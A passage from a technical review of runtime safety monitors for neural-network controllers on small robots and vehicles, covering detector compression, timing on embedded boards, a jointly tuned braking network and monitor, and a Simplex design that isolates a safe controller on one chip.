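All three searches chose greyscale. The smallest images chosen were 29 by 29 pixels, or 841 numbers, where the original used about 150,000. With these images, the monitor's AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.831 for the original. This matches the 3.5% loss reported for the β-VAE, along with a 37.5% shorter response time.

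The time saved is modest, given that the input is about 180 times smaller. Much of the remaining time must be spent on work that doesn't shrink with the network's input, such as receiving the camera image, exchanging messages and computing the statistics after the encoder. A greyscale version with 212 by 212 pixels had a slightly better rating than the original, at 0.837, so colour wasn't helping to detect these anomalies.

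The optical-flow detector's response time fell by 51.2%, with a 0.7% loss in AUROC. That loss matches the drop from 0.997 for the original to 0.990 for a version that used 96-by-128-pixel images and 8-bit arithmetic.

These ratings come from tests with digitally added rain and snow and altered brightness. The search needs examples of the anomalies, so it may remove details that would have revealed other kinds of anomalies.

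### 8-bit arithmetic and unsuitable accelerators

Networks normally compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces these with 8-bit integers, each representing a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.02, the value 0.517 is stored as the integer 26, which represents 0.52. The network then needs about a quarter of the memory, and many processors compute faster with integers.

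After rounding, the smallest β-VAE's rating rose from 0.802 to 0.817, perhaps because Yuhas and colleagues had to recalibrate the statistics for the 8-bit version. The smallest optical-flow detector's rating fell from 0.942 to 0.904.

The speedup depends on where each step of the computation runs. Feng and colleagues attached an Edge TPU, Google's accelerator for 8-bit networks, to a Raspberry Pi 3B+ by USB and measured three detectors.

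| Detector | Pi alone, floating point | Pi with Edge TPU, 8-bit | Memory before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, encoder only | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms | 14.3 and 3.7 MB |
| Optical flow, one flow field | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms | 8.7 and 2.4 MB |
| VAE that rebuilds the image | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms | 101.0 and 25.5 MB |

The β-VAE became 11 times as fast, while the VAE that rebuilds the image became 42% slower. The accelerator couldn't run most of the decoder, so intermediate results had to go back to the Pi over a slow USB connection. A detector that needs only the encoder does half the arithmetic, but on such hardware its speed advantage is much more than twofold.

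The optical-flow detector gained less because the Pi's own processor still had to compute the optical flow, which took 31.7 ms. The 58.3 ms version uses only one flow field because the full version, with six, took about half a second on the Pi. Feng and colleagues compared unquantised versions on dangerous movements in the simulator and found an F1 score of 0.54 with one flow field and 0.86 with six. The good detection results and the short running time therefore come from different versions of the detector.

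An accelerator can also force changes to the network. The β-VAE used an activation function called leaky ReLU, which the Edge TPU doesn't support. The usual replacement is plain ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. But this encoder outputs the logarithm of each latent variable's variance, which is negative whenever the variance is below 1. With ReLU, the network couldn't represent such variances, and its latent variables no longer separated the properties of the scene. Yuhas and colleagues solved this by training the network to output the variance itself, which is never negative. By their measure, the latent variables then separated these properties better than in the original network.

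On the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano, the β-VAE was unexpectedly slower with 16-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit in most configurations, probably because converting the numbers took longer than the faster arithmetic saved. With small images, using 8-bit arithmetic on the ordinary processor was faster than using the graphics processor.

Splitting the monitor into several programs didn't help either. Robots often run ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs exchange messages. A β-VAE split into a chain of these programs responded more slowly than a single program on every type of hardware. It also didn't process more images per second, although a chain could in principle work on several images at once. The researchers suspect that the programs spent time waiting while the computer moved data in and out of memory.

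### Three programs in 2 GB

Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection on a Mobile Robot*, put an optical-flow detector on a newer Duckiebot with a 2 GB Jetson Nano and a real-time kernel. The robot also ran a classical lane follower and an 8-bit neural network for detecting objects. To imitate snow, they dropped confetti in front of the robot, and the detector stopped the robot. Without confetti, the robot reached the end of the track with no false alarm. They don't say how many runs they made.

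When each program ran alone, the detector took 53 ms on average, the lane follower 40 ms and the object detector 163 ms. When all three ran together, the detector's response time stayed below 800 ms and the lane follower still met its deadlines, but the object detector became much slower. The processor was busy almost all the time, and the three programs filled the memory, so the computer had to keep swapping data between memory and slower storage. This probably slowed the object detector the most because it needs the most memory.

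A detector that takes 53 ms when run alone can thus need several hundred milliseconds on a shared board, so its standalone time is a poor guide to how fast it will raise an alarm. The object detector only displayed its results and didn't steer or brake, so nobody had to decide how much delay was acceptable. Yuhas and Easwaran addressed this question in 2023 by tuning a detector and a braking network together.

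### Smaller encoders in 2024 and 2025

The Nanyang group later shrank the encoder itself. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) removed layers, set unimportant weights to zero and used lower precision. On a Jetson Nano, this cut the β-VAE's execution time by 38% and lowered its AUROC by 1%. For the optical-flow detector, it cut execution time by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU, and kept the AUROC within 5% of the original.

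The compressed networks modelled images less well than the originals but detected anomalies almost as well. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if compression raises the KL divergence of normal and anomalous images by about the same amount, the anomalous ones still score higher. But when compression went too far, with about 90% of the optical-flow detector's weights at zero, the scores of all images collapsed and the AUROC dropped sharply.

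Compression reduced memory use much more than running time. Removing one fully connected layer shrank the β-VAE from 67 MB to 27 MB. Also removing a convolutional layer shrank it to 1.6 MB but lowered its AUROC. The uncompressed detector was not very accurate. It flagged 95.5% of the overly bright images but also 25% of the normal ones.

In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) trained a small network to imitate the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. They also required each latent variable of the small network to keep its meaning, so that the monitor could still tell rain from an unfamiliar background. They ran it on the Jetson Nano's ordinary processor because another network might be using the graphics processor. Removing half the neurons cut the time per image from 132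 ms to 54 ms and the model's size from 12.4 MB to 4.4 MB.

The paper describes detection performance as preserved after compression, but the AUROC fell from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for the background. For rain, this means that the share of pairs in which a rainy image scored below a normal one rose from 3% to about 14%.

### Faster boards since 2025

Newer boards remove much of the computing time that caused the Duckiebot's collisions. *OrEdge* (2026) reports that the same anomaly detector took 210 to 802 ms on a Raspberry Pi 3 and 31 to 125 ms on a Pi 5, which is six to seven times as fast. That detector monitors software systems, not camera images, but a similar speed-up would shorten the Duckiebot's 542 ms check to about 80 ms.

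The newer Jetson Orin Nano also has more memory. The board used in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of traffic sign recognition in a car, has 8 GB, four times as much as the Jetson Nano. The CPU and GPU still share this memory.

Much larger detectors now run in real time on the more powerful boards. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes work on PixOOD, a detector that marks unfamiliar objects within an image. The detector divides the image into small patches, extracts features with a pretrained network, and compares each patch with stored examples of 19 known classes.

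On a Jetson AGX Orin, the original software processed 4.26 images per second, even with a small pretrained network. The last step, which turns the comparisons into a score, ran on the CPU and took most of the time. Moving it to the GPU raised the speed to 16 images per second. The researchers then computed the scores in advance for a grid of possible inputs, so the detector only had to look them up, and compiled the whole detector with NVIDIA's TensorRT software. Together, these changes raised the speed to 75 images per second.

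Lower precision also caused errors here. In 16-bit arithmetic on the Orin, one operation produced results almost unrelated to the correct ones, and the researchers had to replace it with a more explicit version of the same calculation.

PixOOD still raises many false alarms at the higher speed. On full-size images, de Martino and colleagues measured an average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) of 87.5% when they counted only the road area. Over the whole image it was 0.2%, because the detector also flagged a lot beside the road. A car could use it only together with something that reliably identifies the road.

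A monitor can also run inside the camera. *TinyGLASS* (Bonazzi, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) puts a detector for faulty industrial parts on a Sony image sensor that has its own neural-network accelerator and 8 MB of memory. The detector processes 20 images per second and sends a map of anomaly scores to a Raspberry Pi 5. Its AUROC was 94.2%, compared with 99.1% for the full-size detector. Nearly all of the loss came from the smaller network, and 8-bit arithmetic accounted for only 0.4 points.

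Each image uses 4 millijoules, or 0.08 W at 20 images per second, presumably not counting the Pi. For comparison, the railway-door detector in *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* runs on a Jetson AGX Xavier that draws 8 to 12 W. A monitor inside the camera would leave the robot's main processor and memory to the controller. However, road scenes vary far more than parts on a production line, and none of these studies tested such a sensor on a moving robot.

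Microcontrollers, which are even smaller, can run detectors for simpler tasks. In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) estimate a network's uncertainty by predicting each layer's features from the layer before. Their method typically needs 40 to 60% less storage and 25 to 35% less time than running several networks or adding early outputs, and it detects the network's failures with an AUROC of about 0.9. *TCUQ* (2025) covers microcontrollers with as little as tens of kilobytes of working memory, and measures both the computing time and the delay between the start of a problem and its detection.

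FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can configure, are faster still. *Distilling Normalizing Flows for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2026) estimates 5 to 25 nanoseconds for detectors of unusual particle collisions. In *Exploiting temporal parallelism for LSTM Autoencoder acceleration on FPGA* (2026), Leftheriotis, Masouros and colleagues ran a detector for sensor readings over time up to 79.6 times as fast as on the server hardware used for comparison. None of these detectors takes camera images as input, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast a monitor for a steering network would run.

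### Times that depend on the software and the load

Running time can differ more between two monitors on the same board than between two boards. In *RAMS* (2026), perception models on a Jetson Orin took 3.4 ms with TensorRT, which used the graphics processor, and 127.5 ms with software that used only the CPU. A designer who reserves the graphics processor for the controller therefore can't expect the monitor to reach the speeds researchers report for the board.

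Slow outliers still occur. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports that one network took between about 80 and 250 ms to run on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano. If a monitor took that long, a car at 50 km/h would travel between 1.1 and 3.5 m during each check.

Responding to an alarm can take longer than the check that raises it. On a walking robot with a Jetson AGX Orin, the detector in *When to Adapt* (2026) looks for changes in the surroundings using values that the robot's vision software already computes. When it detects a change, the robot adapts its vision network, which takes about 0.6 s. Over 2,735 frames, the robot adapted 12 times, which took 7 s in total, whereas adapting on every frame would have taken 25 minutes. A false alarm here wastes only a little time, but a robot that needs the adapted network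 to avoid an obstacle would have to wait for it.

Some studies report running times for small devices without measuring them on one. *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge* (2026) uses a desktop Intel processor to simulate an embedded one. *Towards Scalable IoT Deployment for Visual Anomaly Detection via Efficient Compression* (2025) estimates times for a Raspberry Pi by tripling those of a server, because the server's clock is three times as fast. Clock speed is a poor guide to running time. Feng and colleagues measured 7.2 ms for the β-VAE on a 3.5 GHz workstation and 230.5 ms on a 1.4 GHz Raspberry Pi, where scaling by clock speed would have given 18 ms.

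## A detector and a braking network sharing one processor (Nanyang, 2023)

A separate monitor takes computing time from the controller when both run on the same graphics processor (GPU). If the controller then misses its deadlines, the monitor can make the vehicle less safe. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore tuned an emergency-braking network and its monitor together on a 2 GB Jetson Nano. They calculated that the tuned pair had a third of the risk of the braking network alone and kept the GPU no busier. The pair fits on the board, but the risk figures are much less certain because the formulas used would give the same result for a monitor that raised alarms at random.

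### Risk as probability times severity

The braking network is YOLOv7-tiny, an object detector that detects vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image. For each frame, the system brakes if the braking network finds an obstacle or the monitor raises an alarm, and otherwise does nothing. It misses a hazard if neither network reacts to an obstacle, and it brakes needlessly if either reacts on a clear road.

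Yuhas and Easwaran multiply the probability of each failure by its severity and add the results:

R = 3 · P(missed hazard) + 1 · P(needless braking).

A missed hazard has the higher severity because it can lead to a head-on collision, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Both probabilities are shares of all frames. If the system missed a hazard in 2% of frames and braked needlessly in 5%, the risk would be 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11.

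### How late results become failures

If a network misses its deadline, the software discards its unfinished work, so a late braking network can't brake for an obstacle and a late monitor can't raise an alarm. Without a monitor, the system misses a hazard whenever the braking network fails to detect the obstacle or misses its deadline. Adding a monitor limits these misses to cases where the monitor also raises no alarm, either because it classifies the frame as normal or because it is late too.

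Suppose 20% of frames contain an obstacle. The braking network alone is always on time, misses 5% of the obstacles and brakes needlessly on 1% of the clear frames. Its risk is 3 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.038. Suppose adding a monitor takes so much GPU time that the braking network is late on 30% of frames. The braking network then fails on 33.5% of the obstacles. If the monitor raises an alarm for half of these, the system still misses 16.75% of the obstacles, and the risk from those misses is 3 × 0.2 × 0.1675 ≈ 0.10. This is more than double the risk without the monitor, and the monitor's false alarms would add to it.

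### Whether both networks miss the same hazards

How much a monitor helps depends on how often it is silent when the controller fails. If the controller misses 5% of hazards and the monitor misses 10%, both miss the same hazard 0.5% of the time when their failures are independent. If they always fail together, both miss 5%, and the monitor adds no protection at all. For cases in between,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

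where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 1.2%.

Yuhas and Easwaran assume that the two networks' results are independent as long as both finish on time, and they justify this by training the monitor separately. A detector that reads the controller's features wouldn't be independent, because if the controller's early layers miss a pedestrian in the rain, the pedestrian is also missing from the features that the detector scores. But separate training removes only one common cause of failure, since both networks in the braking system process the same camera image and were trained on the same 20 video clips.

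A monitor should raise alarms most often on the frames that the controller gets wrong, so a designer wouldn't want the two to be independent. The risk formulas can't reflect where the alarms occur, because they include correct and false alarms only as a sum. A monitor that raised the same number of alarms at random, and took equally long, would get the same risk. For a given pair of networks, the calculated risk also changes linearly with the number of alarms, so the best threshold is always at one end of its range, giving either as many alarms as possible or as few as possible. Counting the test frames on which both networks fail would avoid assuming independence and take into account whether alarms occur on the frames that the controller gets wrong.

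### Evidence on shared failures

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors. With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.73 for small colour photographs. With separate training data, different numbers of layers and different starting weights, it was still 0.58 and 0.65. Most of the drop came from using separate data. In the example above, with a correlation of 0.58, both networks would miss the same 4.3% of hazards, close to the worst case of 5%.

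Because a monitor and a controller have different tasks, they probably share fewer errors than two classifiers do. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate.

Object detectors show the same pattern. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared seven of them in CARLA. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, counting both false detections and missed objects. YOLOv8n and FCOS, which have different architectures, were both wrong on 7.8%. Given the reported error rates, independent errors would coincide on at most 3 to 4% of objects. The two YOLO versions were therefore both wrong at least four times as often as expected from independent errors, and YOLOv8n and FCOS about two and a half times as often.

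A monitor with a different sensor isn't necessarily independent of the controller either. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a simulated car steered by a neural network. A monitor that used no machine learning watched for obstacles with a laser scanner and could trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed every crash with the monitor switched on.

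In normal traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the crashes that an early version of the controller would have caused, but only 57% of those of the most trained version. The most trained version had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the situations it still failed in were too hard for the monitor as well. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the most trained version crashed 26% less often per kilometre than the early version when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did.

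These controllers were very immature and crashed about once every 1 to 3.5 km without the monitor, so the percentages won't apply to a finished car. But the experiment shows that a monitor's miss rate can change when only the controller changes. As Terrosi and colleagues conclude, developers have to test the monitor and controller together again after every change to the controller. The Nanyang braking system needs the same retesting, because every new image size or retraining produces a different controller.

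None of these experiments paired an object detector with a separately trained image monitor, so the correlation for such a pair is unknown. Some architectures let the safety layer use results from the learned system it protects. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), this preserves the original safety guarantee only if those results come from functions independent of the one it protects.

### Tuning both networks together

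Yuhas and Easwaran recorded 50,000 images in CARLA and added rain with software at ten levels, from 0 to 90%. They trained both networks on images with 0 or 10% rain. They treated anything above 10% as anomalous because the braking network began to perform worse at that point.

At the time, the Jetson Nano couldn't run two programs on its GPU at once, so the networks ran one after the other, with the monitor always first. The braking network occupied the GPU for nearly the whole period even with small images, so a monitor that ran second would rarely have finished in time.

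The researchers varied the image size for each network, the type of monitor and both alarm thresholds. One type of monitor was a VAE that used only its encoder and scored the latent variable most sensitive to rain. The other was a VAE that rebuilt the image. Each new combination of image sizes and monitor type required training two networks, so trying them all would have taken too long.

The researchers used Bayesian optimisation instead. After each round, the software fits a statistical model to the combinations tried so far. The model estimates the risk of each untried combination and how uncertain that estimate is. The software then picks the combinations that promise the largest improvement, and the researchers train and measure them. If a pair keeps the GPU busier than the braking network alone did, the software records a very high risk to steer the search elsewhere. Changing the thresholds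 requires no new training, because the software can apply any threshold to stored scores. In 100 repeated searches, the method found the best solution within 30 rounds 75% of the time and was faster than a grid search.

| Design | Deadline | Braking network's image | Monitor's image | GPU busy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking network alone, 4 Hz | 250 ms | 192 × 192 | none | 92.5% | 0.634 |
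| Pair, 4 Hz | 250 ms | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92.3% | 0.210 |
| Pair, 3 Hz | 333 ms | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66.5% | 0.274 |
| Pair, 5 Hz | 200 ms | no feasible design | no feasible design | – | – |

At four frames per second, the risk fell from 0.634 to 0.210. The paper reports this as a 42.3% reduction, which matches the absolute difference; the relative reduction is 67%. To make room for the monitor, the search cut the braking network's image from 192 to 160 pixels on each side, which reduced the total number of pixels by 31%. It also lowered the network's detection threshold from 0.20 to 0.14, so it brakes for less certain detections. An engineer who tuned the braking network first and added a monitor afterwards would have kept the larger image and the higher threshold.

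The encoder-only monitor had a lower risk than the image-rebuilding one in every experiment. The image-rebuilding monitor was slower and often missed its deadline. Because it ran first, it also left less time for the braking network.

### Limits on speed

Based on the utilisation figures, each of the three working designs in the table kept the GPU busy for 221 to 231 ms per frame on average, too long for five frames per second, which allows only 200 ms per frame. The design with the largest braking image was the fastest of the three, so much of the time probably went into work that doesn't depend on that image's size. If so, shrinking the image further would save little. At 4 Hz, a car driving at 50 km/h travels 3.5 m between frames.

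The risk of 0.274 at 3 Hz is harder to explain, because it is 30% higher than the 0.210 at 4 Hz. The pair tuned for 4 Hz could also run at 3 Hz, where it would finish late less often, so the best risk at 3 Hz should be about as low as 0.210. Yuhas and Easwaran describe the two results as on par and conclude that extra time stops helping once accuracy is the limit. The search may have stopped before it found the best design, or the networks may have turned out worse by chance, since training the same network twice gives different results. The gap suggests that a small difference in risk is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

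### A low risk made up mostly of needless braking

More than half of the remaining risk at 4 Hz came from needless braking. Since this error has a severity of 1, it occurred on between 10.5% and 21% of all frames. If these frames were spread evenly, the car would brake for no reason every 1.2 to 2.4 s.

The system's design makes needless braking hard to avoid. Every alarm triggers emergency braking, even when there is no obstacle, so a correct alarm about heavy rain on a clear road counts as needless braking. Eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset counted as anomalous. A milder response, such as slowing down, would suit a rain alarm better, but the risk model allows only braking or doing nothing. The severity values also favour frequent alarms, because one missed hazard counts as much as three needless stops.

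A car that braked on every frame would never miss a hazard, and its risk would equal the share of frames without an obstacle. Yuhas and Easwaran don't report that share. It could be small, because any vehicle or pedestrian in the image counted as a reason to brake, however far away. If it were about 21%, the tuned pair would do no better than braking on every frame. The tuned monitor threshold was 0.99 at both 3 and 4 Hz, which is presumably almost at the end of its range. This fits the observation that, under the independence assumption, the best threshold lies at an extreme. The search may have chosen a monitor that raises an alarm on most frames.

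The printed formulas also contain two apparent errors that would make the pair look safer than it is. First, they count every late result from the braking network alone as a missed hazard, even on a clear road, but count a late result from the pair only if there is an obstacle. Second, the formula for the pair contains a subtraction that cancels all the obstacles the braking network overlooks, if the monitor's alarms don't depend on the braking network's timing. These errors may be only in the paper, not in the software that computed the results.

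A single weighted number also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from fewer missed hazards. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring three things separately: how much a monitor improves safety, what hazards remain, and how much it reduces the system's ability to do its job. Measuring the third for the Nanyang pair would have made the frequent braking obvious.

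Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge other limits. The calculated risk is valid only if the test images contain the same mix of situations as real driving, which is difficult to ensure outside a simulator. They tested a single camera, with no radar or laser scanner. They also treat successive frames as independent, although rain that hides a pedestrian in one frame probably hides the same pedestrian in the next. If a system had an independent 5% chance of missing an obstacle in each frame, it would miss the obstacle in four consecutive frames, or for one second, once in 160,000 cases. In persistent rain this could happen far more often, so a designer can't infer from the risk per frame how often the car would crash.

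### Sharing a GPU since 2023

On newer Jetson boards, one network no longer has to wait for the other to finish, because NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use the GPU at the same time. According to an NVIDIA reply in the forum thread *Jetson Orin with JetPack6.1 support MPS?*, Jetson has supported MPS since version 12.5 of the company's CUDA software.

Running networks side by side saves time only if a single network leaves part of the GPU idle. In *DARIS* (Babaei, 2025), a desktop RTX 2080 Ti processed 627 images per second when it ran one copy of the small classifier ResNet18 on one image at a time, and up to 1,158 when it ran several copies at once. For UNet, which uses more of the GPU by itself, the rate rose only from 241 to 281. The Jetson Nano's much smaller GPU probably has less idle capacity, so a monitor would still slow the braking network there.

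The DARIS scheduler also divides each network into stages, so a high-priority network can go first whenever a stage ends instead of waiting for a whole network to finish. At 150% of the GPU's rated full load, none of the high-priority networks missed a deadline, and at the best settings about 2% or less of the accepted low-priority jobs were late. But the reported rates for ResNet18 imply that the scheduler rejected about 36% of low-priority jobs before they started. If a designer gave the monitor low priority on an equally overloaded processor, more than a third of the frames would go unchecked.

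In *EdgeServing*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer to run networks one at a time, because running them side by side makes response times less predictable. When time is short, their networks can stop at an early layer and return a rougher result. In the braking system, a network that is running late could do the same instead of returning nothing. They didn't test whether a rough result would be good enough to brake on.

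A monitor needs no special scheduling if the controller is idle between decisions. The robot monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) computes for 27 ms while the robot carries out its current action. It delays the controller by only 0.008 ms on average, and none of 500 measured steps missed the 100 ms deadline. The Nanyang braking network left no such gap because it kept the GPU busy for more than 90% of each period.

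Dividing the GPU can also stop the networks from delaying each other. NVIDIA introduced this option in 2026 for its Jetson Thor board, which is far more powerful than the Nano. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency*, one part gets 12 of the GPU's 20 processing units and the other gets 8, and each part has its own cache and share of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA lists safety monitoring among the uses. A monitor in the smaller part could run on every frame without blocking the controller, but the controller would lose access to those 8 units even while the monitor was idle.

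The feature isn't ready for a safety system yet. NVIDIA labels it a technology preview. In the forum thread *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a user reports that programs on the smaller part froze at start-up if the larger part was already busy. NVIDIA staff couldn't reproduce the fault with a different program.

Moving the monitor to the CPU avoids competition for the GPU's processing units but not for memory. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share one memory, as they do on Jetson boards. While the GPU ran a language model, typical robot tasks on the CPU, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. Restricting the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units barely helped, because the tasks were waiting for data from memory.

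The Ripple scheduler therefore limits memory traffic. It splits the GPU's work at layer boundaries and lets the next layers run only if the data they read won't make a waiting CPU task late. It was the only method tested that kept late CPU results within the 2% target and also met the deadlines of a vision-language model on the GPU. A language model reads about 15 GB for each word fragment it produces, far more than a small braking network needs per frame, so the braking network would probably slow a monitor on a Jetson's CPU less than a language model would.

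## Keeping the monitor isolated from the controller (Pisa, 2025)

On the Nanyang robots, the monitor and the other programs ran under one copy of Linux, so a Linux crash would have stopped them all. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety...*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divided a single chip into two isolated parts, one running the neural network and the other running a monitor and a simple backup controller. This monitor needs very little computing time because it checks whether the machine is close to danger, not whether the input is unfamiliar. It therefore catches different failures from an anomaly detector.

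### A capable controller and a safe one

The design follows the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to test new controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous. A high-performance controller normally drives the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. A second controller performs worse but is simple enough to trust, and may only brake. A monitor decides which controller's commands reach the motors. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* that only the second controller and the switching logic need verification. This makes the architecture attractive for neural networks, which are hard to verify.

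The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the states in which it can do so the recoverable region. For a vehicle whose safe controller brakes as hard as possible, the region contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than the braking distance

d = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a the maximum deceleration.

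Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so with an obstacle 26 m ahead the safe controller can still prevent a crash. But if the network stays in control for another 100 ms at the same speed, the obstacle is only 24 m away at the next check, and the car can't stop in time. The monitor has to check the state that the next command would lead to. It can simulate one step ahead or require an extra margin, 2 m in this example.

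In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control to the network when a simulation predicts no further switch soon, or when the machine is well inside the recoverable region. They also retrain the network while the safe controller is in control.

On a simulated pendulum, networks trained with each dangerous command replaced by a safe one produced a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with a penalty for such commands produced none. A monitor that corrects a network's mistakes during training can thus leave the network dependent on the monitor.

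A sudden switch can also cause harm. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the example of a pacemaker in which switching controllers makes the heart rate jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute. So on DeepNNCar, they mixed the commands of the steering network and the lane detector, using reinforcement learning to choose the weights. The car left the track 60% less often than with the network alone. However, a mixture of a safe and an unsafe command isn't necessarily safe. If one controller brakes at 6 m/s² and the other accelerates at 2 m/s², equal weights produce braking at only 2 m/s². The researchers therefore limit the method to machines that can tolerate occasional constraint violations.

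### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues, most of them at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, used an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip with four main processor cores. A hypervisor, software that runs directly on the chip beneath the operating systems, divides the cores, memory and connected devices between two virtual machines. The "rich domain" runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe domain" reads the sensors that matter for safety, drives the motors, and runs the monitor and the safe controller.

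The researchers treat everything in the rich domain as untrustworthy, including Linux and the deep-learning libraries, which contain large amounts of code not written to safety standards. If any of it crashes, the backup controller can take over because the safe domain has its own cores and its own connection to the motors.

The split also helps against missed deadlines, because the safe domain switches controllers if Linux doesn't deliver a new command from the neural network in time. The monitor must also run on time while the network is under heavy load, but heavy memory use on one core can slow programs on the others, as in the DeepPicar tests. The hypervisor limits this interference by giving each domain its own part of the cache and a reserved share of memory bandwidth.

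An attacker who takes over Linux can send false commands but can't change the monitor. On the rover, the domains exchange data through two one-way buffers in shared memory, and the rich domain can read but not write to the one that carries sensor data from the safe domain. The hypervisor can also shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore it from a backup, but the researchers didn't test this.

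A power failure or a fault in the chip or the hypervisor could still stop both domains. Two separate computers would protect against more of these faults, but Nesti and colleagues consider them unsuitable for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power.

### Balancing a pendulum every 4 ms

The first test machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by turning the arm, and it has 4 ms for each command. The rich domain had three cores and 2 GB of memory. The safe domain had one core, 256 MB of memory and a real-time operating system.

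The monitor runs every 2 ms and computes an instability index,

I = xᵀPx.

The four numbers in x are the angles of the pole and the arm and the speeds at which those angles are changing. Doubling all four quadruples the index. The researchers calculated the 4-by-4 matrix P in advance from a model of the pendulum. They chose it so that the safe controller can bring the pole back upright from any state with an index below 1.

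When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller. It switches back only after the index falls below 0.1, when the deviations are about a third as large as at the boundary. Without this gap between the two thresholds, the monitor could switch rapidly back and forth.

To check the boundary, the researchers ran simulations from many states on it while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The safe controller recovered from all of them, though the researchers acknowledge that sampling can't prove the boundary correct. They also left out the prediction of the next state, although the safety guarantee requires it. They judged this acceptable because the boundary was conservative and no command had pushed the pendulum beyond recovery in their experiments.

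In the illustrated test, someone pushed the pendulum hard and the neural network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then returned control to the network. The researchers give no success rate over repeated pushes.

Computing the index took at most 0.38 microseconds (µs), since it requires only about 20 multiplications. In 10,000 measurements, the time from sending the state to receiving the network's command ranged from 289 to 3,976 µs, so the slowest command arrived only 24 µs before the end of the period. The network has only 769 parameters and needs about 640 multiplications, so Linux and the deep-learning software probably caused almost all of the delay.

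At one command every 4 ms, 10,000 measurements cover only 40 s of operation. A longer run might well include a late command, and then the safe domain's check for new commands would matter. The researchers don't report a test in which they deliberately stopped Linux or delayed the network.

### A rover in a corridor

The second machine was a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini rover, which had to drive about 20 m along a corridor with two turns. A LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, delivers ten scans a second, so the control period is 100 ms. The safe domain reduces each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side, and sends them to the network, which computes the speed and rate of turn. The camera only recognises a QR code at the end of the course, so this experiment doesn't test a network that steers from images.

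The monitor uses three safety zones around the rover. If an obstacle enters the outermost zone, the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s. In the middle zone the limit is 1 m/s, and in the innermost zone the rover stops until a person allows it to continue. The network keeps steering in the first two zones. The network's normal speed limit is also 1 m/s, so in ordinary operation only the stop changes anything.

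Nesti and colleagues found suitable zone sizes by experiment, because the rover slips on the smooth floor. They drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed and stopped it before it hit the wall. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe domain commanded a stop within one 100 ms period. At 1 m/s, the rover travels up to 10 cm in that time before it begins to brake.

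To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's commands from outside, so the requested speed could reach 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and entered the outer zones several times, but the safe controller limited its speed, and it reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

This run was a demanding test of the side zones. The researchers had made them small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They considered the small zones sufficient partly because the network's design limits its output to 1 m/s, but that limit is in the untrusted part of the system, and the attack removed it. One successful run doesn't show that the side zones would prevent every collision at the higher speed.

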